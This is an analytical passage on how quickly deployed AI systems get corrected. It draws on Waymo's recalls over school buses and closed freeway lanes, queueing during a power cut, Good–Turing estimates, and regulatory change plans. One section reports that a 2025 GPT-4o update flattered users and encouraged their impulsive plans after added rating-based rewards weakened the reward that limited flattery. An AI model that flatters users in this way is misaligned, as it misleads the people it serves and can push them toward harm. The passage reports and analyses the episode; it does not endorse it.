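US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly but then drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces this to a software release dated 20 August. The release changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do, and this affected an existing feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The software now sometimes classified a waiting Waymo as an obstacle to the bus and moved it out of the way.

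An improvement to one part had exposed a fault in how another part used its output, much as retraining the insurer's shared language service could disrupt the components that depend on it. Central updates spread mistakes as efficiently as corrections, and this release put the fault into 3,067 vehicles.

The filing gives enough dates to measure the delay.

| Stage | Dates in 2025 | Days |
|---|---|---|
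| First known event to the decision to release a correction | 22 September – 30 October | 38 |
| Decision to the first updated cars | 30 October – 5 November | 6 |
| First to last updated car | 5–17 November | 12 |

Waymo released the correction outside its normal schedule, so it was already hurrying. It spent most of the eight weeks noticing the fault, finding its cause and writing the new code. Learning on the spot would still have required noticing the fault, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone receives no signal that it did wrong, and any police citation comes later.

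Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. If they involved 12 different cars, about 0.4% of the fleet received one, compared with the 0.03% that Drexler's $1/N$ argument gives for a fault that developers correct immediately. The share of cars affected by the fault was probably higher, because the first known event did not lead to a citation. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator to Waymo, refers to 19 violations documented by the school district in Austin, Texas, though some may have had other causes.

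Violations continued after the correction. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings on one of them. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Human error caused this violation, so retraining the driving model on Waymo's earlier failures would not have prevented it.

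In November 2026, the regulator began examining whether the correction was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Both can be true if later changes solved problems that the correction did not.

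### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo had more trouble with freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on one day, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo found that the system had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards.

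As with the new whiplash tariff, many copies met the same situation at almost the same time. A closed ramp affects every car that reaches it that day, and an update that takes weeks to release comes too late to help the later ones.

Waymo installed a correction in all its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June. The correction improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway service resumed from 25 June, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), and Waymo stopped freeway trips elsewhere too. The new recall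 covers 4,488 vehicles and has no final remedy yet.

The June correction did not end these errors, and nobody outside Waymo can tell whether it made them rarer without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove. The cars have repeated an error that few people would make, but they could still be safer than people on average. Waymo says they have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

### How often the next event will be new

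Each correction removes one kind of error. Developers will eventually correct most unforeseen errors if these come from a short list of rare situations, but they will never finish if new kinds of situations keep appearing.

The *Good–Turing estimate*, which grew out of Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War, shows which case the developers are in. Suppose a fleet has recorded $N=1{,}000{,}000$ unusual events and sorted them into types, and $n_1=20{,}000$ of the events are of types that it has seen exactly once. The chance that the next event is of a new type is about

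$$P_{\text{new}}\approx\frac{n_1}{N}=\frac{20{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}=2\%$$

Of the million recorded events, 20,000 are of a type that appears only once. Each of those would have been new to a fleet that had recorded only the others. The next real event can be treated in nearly the same way as a randomly chosen event from the record, so the chance that its type is new is about 2%.

The next million events would then include up to 20,000 of types not in the present records. The chance that an event is of a new type falls as the records grow, at a rate that depends on how many rare types there are. In many collections, such as the words in a body of text, the number of types grows roughly as $N^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so the chance of a new type falls roughly in proportion to $N^{\alpha-1}$.

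| Recorded events | Chance of a new type, $\alpha=0.5$ | Chance of a new type, $\alpha=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 2% |
| 10 million | 0.63% | 1.3% |
| 100 million | 0.20% | 0.80% |

With $\alpha=0.8$, the chance of meeting a new situation is still more than a third of its original value after a hundred times as much experience. A larger fleet collects experience faster, but it also meets more new situations per day. According to reports in Claims Journal, Waymo plans to increase its fleet to 20,000 cars. At first, that fleet would meet new situations several times as often as the present one, although each car would be no more likely to meet one.

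A system can handle a new type of event without error. If it handles 99.9% of new types acceptably, 20,000 new types cause 20 errors. In the long run, generalisation matters more than the speed of updates, because developers can correct only what has already gone wrong, while better generalisation reduces errors on types that nobody has recorded.

The estimate also depends on how narrowly the types of event are defined. A sign closing a ramp in Phoenix, a row of cones near San Francisco and a police car slowing traffic could count as three types or as one type called "closed road". If they count as one, the autumn incidents were a known problem that Waymo had failed to correct, but if they count as three, some of the incidents may have been new. Events could sensibly be grouped together when a correction for one also works for the next, though developers often learn whether it does only after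 releasing it.

Finally, the formula assumes that next year's events come from the same mixture as last year's. A new law or expansion to a new city breaks that assumption.

### Restrictions and shared facts

Waymo can stop its cars from going where they might fail, which is much quicker than retraining. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, and slowed down but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted the fleet the same day. It changed the cars' maps and used weather controls to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. More than two weeks later, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

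Engineers need to understand much less to restrict a system than to correct it. They only have to know roughly where the danger is, and if they draw the boundary too widely, they lose some fares. A restriction also gives them time for testing. The insurer could do the same by sending every claim with a sketch to a human adjuster from the day the first one goes wrong. But a restriction works only for situations that the system or its operators can recognise beforehand, and engineers cannot keep a car off every road where lanes might close.

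An operator can also give a system new facts faster than new skills. For example, it can send every car the location of a closed ramp within minutes, without changing the parameters that control its driving. This works only if the car already has an interface for using that information.

Such information was missing during San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025, which affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and so many cars asked at once that the answers came late. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street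 with their hazard lights flashing.

A backlog of requests can build up suddenly. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receive 5, so hardly anyone waits, and a few broken traffic lights would cause no difficulty. If a power cut raises the number to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait half an hour.

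Waymo had foreseen dark signals and handled smaller power cuts in the same way, but it had not prepared for so many simultaneous requests. The event combined familiar elements in a new way, and testing one car at one junction would not have revealed the problem. Waymo paused the service, then began a fleet-wide update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross with less delay. The update should shorten the queue next time, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had added for safety.

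### Faster updates and missed tests

Some software already learns from its users within hours. Cursor Tab, the code-completion tool with a two-hour cycle, learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Its developers illustrated the method in 2025 with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making none. If a programmer accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

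$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model learns to stay silent when acceptance is less than 25% likely. The developers reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them.

Code suggestion is unusually well suited to fast learning because feedback arrives in seconds and in huge quantities, and a bad suggestion takes only a moment of the programmer's attention. Insurance claims have none of these advantages. Even in programming, acceptance measures what users like at the time, and they may accept code with a fault that appears months later.

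OpenAI met a similar problem with a slower and more heavily tested release. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had run its usual tests, which included no specific test for flattery, and a trial with a small share of users had gone well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

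OpenAI later said that several changes had each looked helpful alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and restoring the old version took about a day.

Testing before release did not catch the fault, but keeping fixed versions made it easy to undo. A model that changed a little with every conversation would have had no obvious version to return to unless its developers had saved copies. The episode also shows that an extra week of testing helps little if no test measures what has changed. Both Cursor's short cycle and OpenAI's longer one have this weakness.

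### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Medical regulators have tried to allow learning after release while still requiring prior approval. In December 2022, the US Congress authorised *predetermined change control plans* for medical devices. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves both, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application.

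The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under the guidance, a plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan can cover both automatic and manual updates and let copies in different hospitals change differently, but the device has to keep its intended use.

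A plan for a program that finds tumours in microscope images, for example, might let the manufacturer retrain it on slides from new hospitals, provided its accuracy on a fixed set of test slides does not fall. That would address the drop in accuracy at unfamiliar hospitals. The plan would not let the manufacturer retrain the program to detect a different disease.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for systems it classes as high-risk. A provider must repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) exempts changes in a system that continues to learn if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Act took effect in August 2024, and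 most high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Both rules are a legal form of confined learning. They suit a foreseen task whose conditions change in foreseeable ways, and they require developers to state in advance how they will tell whether an update did harm. A manufacturer can also describe a broad type of change, such as new scanners, without knowing which scanners will appear. But correcting a problem outside the plan may require a new review, which adds to the delay $d$ while the system is making errors.

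Under US law, carmakers certify their own vehicles and do not need approval for each software version, so regulators check software after its release. This allowed Waymo to finish installing its school-bus correction on 17 November 2025, before filing the recall on 10 December. A year later, the regulator was still trying to establish whether the correction had worked.
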